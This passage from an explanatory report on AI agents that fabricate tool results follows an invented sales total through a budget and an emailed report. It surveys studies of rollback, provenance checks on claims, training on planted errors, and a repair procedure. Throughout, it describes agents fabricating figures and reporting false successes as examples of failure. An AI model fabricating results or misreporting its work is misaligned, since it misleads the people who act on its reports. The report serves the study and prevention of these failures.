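The instruction had no clear effect on repetition, yet the model solved four more tasks with it. Gumaan reports this result but doesn't explain it. Perhaps the instruction made the model more careful in general.

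These were failed calls with accurate error messages, so the remedies only partly apply to an invented result. Banning "48,210" would leave the budget wrong. A description seems more promising, because the harness could replace the invented line with a statement that the query never ran, which would remove the number and keep the warning. Pakhomov and colleagues instead left the error visible and added a truthful note beside it, which helped. Neither study compared this with replacing the error with a note.

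### Restoring an earlier state

Rollback returns the context and the environment to a point before the error, so the two match again. If someone catches the invented sales total at step 3, nothing outside the context has changed, so going back to the end of step 1 takes little work. After step 4, the harness must also restore the budget file, and after step 6, it can't unsend the email.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, measured how much accurate rollback could help agents that operate a desktop computer. They took 83 failed runs by the agent EvoCUA-32B and had a language model mark the step where each run first went wrong. Then they restored an earlier state by replaying the saved actions, and let the agent continue from there five separate times. Going back to the step before the error solved more tasks than starting from scratch with the same number of retries.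 Going back to a step chosen by a language model, or to a random earlier step, also solved more tasks than starting from scratch. The advantage was largest when the agent had few retries. EvoCUA ran at a temperature of 0.7, so it could act differently after a rollback. With greedy decoding, it might have repeated the error.

A rollback often has to go back many steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) continued failed coding runs from various points to estimate when the agent lost its chance of success. Across 47 runs with a median length of 75 steps, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and the point of no return typically came six steps later. By the time someone noticed the failure, a harness that keeps only its last few saved states would have none from before the error.

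Not every error calls for a rollback. In 71% of the successful terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed ones took 12. Agents that tried to fix the wrong problem continued for a median of 21 steps. These figures suggest giving an agent a few steps to fix a mistake and rolling back if it fails, although nobody has tested that rule.

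Rollback fails when it leaves the cause of the error in place. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only about a third of their failed runs, mostly because the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or brief again. Similarly, if the false sales total came from a notes file that the agent reads at the start of each session, returning to step 1 would load the false total again.

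Rolling back a run can also cause new damage. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored by current frameworks may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software prevents this with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. But an agent may word the repeated request differently, so a key based on the original request may not match. A sensible precaution is to keep a list of completed outside actions somewhere that the rollback doesn't erase.

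In much desktop software, a harness cannot restore an earlier state, so the agent has to undo its own actions. Bang and colleagues found that agents rarely do this unprompted. EvoCUA restored the earlier state in less than 1% of cases. Telling agents to restore it raised success rates by an average of 17.9 points, although the gains were much smaller for open models trained specifically for computer use.

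Adding model-based recovery had a small effect on whole-task success. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With two runs per setting, neither change is much larger than the variation between runs. An imperfect rollback can also create a new false belief. In one case, a terminal window covered the font menu after the rollback, and the agent scrolled to find a font as though the menu were still open. The harness should therefore compare the restored state with the intended one before the agent continues.

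### Checking claims before the agent uses them

A harness could stop many fabricated results from spreading by storing each claim only with the tool call that produced it. For a calculated value, it would store the inputs as well. In the sales run, the harness would accept 42,000 because the output from step 1 contains it. It would reject 48,210, which no tool output supports, and then 14.8% and 4,821, which depend on 48,210.

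The harness has to attach the source itself and compare the value with the tool's output, because a model that can invent a sales total can also invent a call number for it. The stored links would also help with repairs, because following them forward from 48,210 leads to the budget of 4,821.

Wang and colleagues proposed this safeguard without testing it. It also can't catch a wrong result from a real tool. If the database had counted some orders twice, 48,210 would be wrong but would still have a real source.

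Stored facts also go out of date, and a claimed action may never have happened, so the agent should reread the relevant file or record before acting on either. In the tests with changed calendar and mail services, agents that read back what they had saved nearly always recovered, and the others nearly always failed. But those agents chose whether to look, and when researchers forced agents to look at a fixed moment in ALFWorld, the average benefit was unclear.

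The harness can also give the agent better evidence. *RECEIPT* (2026) tests a system for agents that operate web services through a terminal, which adds a report to command output. Across 15 pairs of tasks and five models, false successes were 4.9 percentage points less frequent with the report than in the same system without it (95% interval 0.4 to 11.1). The report probably helps, but it is uncertain by how much. Compared with an ordinary terminal setup, the full system reduced false successes by 8.4 points.

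Checking everything takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with replies that look complete but might not be. Truncated results led to more fabrication than any other fault that Kaynar and colleagues tested, whereas agents honestly reported failure in 78.1% of runs when the system denied them permission. The type of fault explained only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, but this was 1.6 times as much as the choice of model explained.

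### Training on planted mistakes

Training can make a model less likely to follow errors in its context. Kumar and colleagues published an early method, SCoRe, in 2024. As Nam and colleagues summarize it, the model makes two attempts at a problem and receives a reward for improving on the first. The training also keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by doing worse on the first attempt.

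Nam and colleagues put wrong answers into the model's context, either as its own earlier replies or as a user's suggestion, and rewarded it for answering correctly anyway. They trained three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters this way on science or social-reasoning questions, and compared them with models that had the same reinforcement learning without the planted errors. The models trained with planted errors had 43% higher accuracy when the context contained wrong earlier replies, and 60% higher when it contained a wrong suggestion from the user.

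These gains are relative and vary a lot. After three wrong replies, Qwen3-4B averaged about 58% accuracy on the science and general-knowledge tests with either kind of training, but on social reasoning, training with planted errors raised its accuracy from 47% to 65%. One weak baseline also raises the 60% figure considerably. Ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-3B much worse at resisting users' errors, cutting its accuracy on one science test from 72% to 14%. Without that model, the published averages give a gain of about 35%.

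The training did not reliably help models with their own failed attempts, and it taught them only to ignore a wrong answer to a question they could still solve from the prompt. The sales agent can't find the true total by ignoring the false one. Training closer to the sales agent's case would plant an invented tool result and reward the agent for calling the tool, but Nam and colleagues did not try this.

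Kansal and colleagues train an agent on its own failures. After a failed run, the model reads its log and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. The system uses these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that leaves the original model unchanged, and then tries the task again. On GAIA, this raised success from 38.8% to 55.8%. Retrying without the training added 10.9 of those 17 points, so the training probably accounts for about six. The adapter did better than putting the same examples in the context, but loading an adapter that didn't fit the task was worse than loading none. The method starts only after a failure has been detected, so an invented figure that everyone believes would not trigger it.

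### Repairing the sales report

Suppose someone discovers the invented total after the agent has emailed the report. Pausing the agent comes first, so that it doesn't act on the figure again. The repair then takes four steps:

1. Run the query through the harness, which returns 39,900. The agent can't work out this number from its context, so asking it to reconsider would probably produce another guess. The need for a new call follows from how the error arose, but none of the repair experiments tested one after an invented result.

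2. Add a message that identifies the error and gives the correct value. It should state that the query at step 2 never ran, that the true total is 39,900, that the budget file still contains 4,821, and that the emailed report is wrong. This step has the best support. A note of this kind helped agents in the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues, who also cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which models corrected 78.7% of errors with a correct hint, 46.3% with an uninformative one and 35.6% with none. Because a single reminder often wore off in Serval's counting task, it seems wise to repeat the correct total before each step that uses it.

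3. Recompute everything that depended on the total, in the order in which the agent first produced it. Growth becomes (39,900 − 42,000) ÷ 42,000, or −5.0%, and the budget becomes 3,990. The agent should save the new budget, read the file back, and then rewrite the report. Replacing the numbers isn't enough, because any sentence about strong growth is now false. The arithmetic is certain, but whether an agent would find every dependent statement is untested, so a person should compare the new report with the old one.

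4. Send the director a correction that gives the old and new figures and states plainly that sales fell. The record of the first email should stay in the agent's context, since an agent that doesn't know about it might send the corrected report as if it were the first. Someone should also ask whether anyone has already committed money against the budget of 4,821. All of this is inference. The repair experiments scored answers, files and databases, and none of them measured whether a person who had read a false report came to know the truth.
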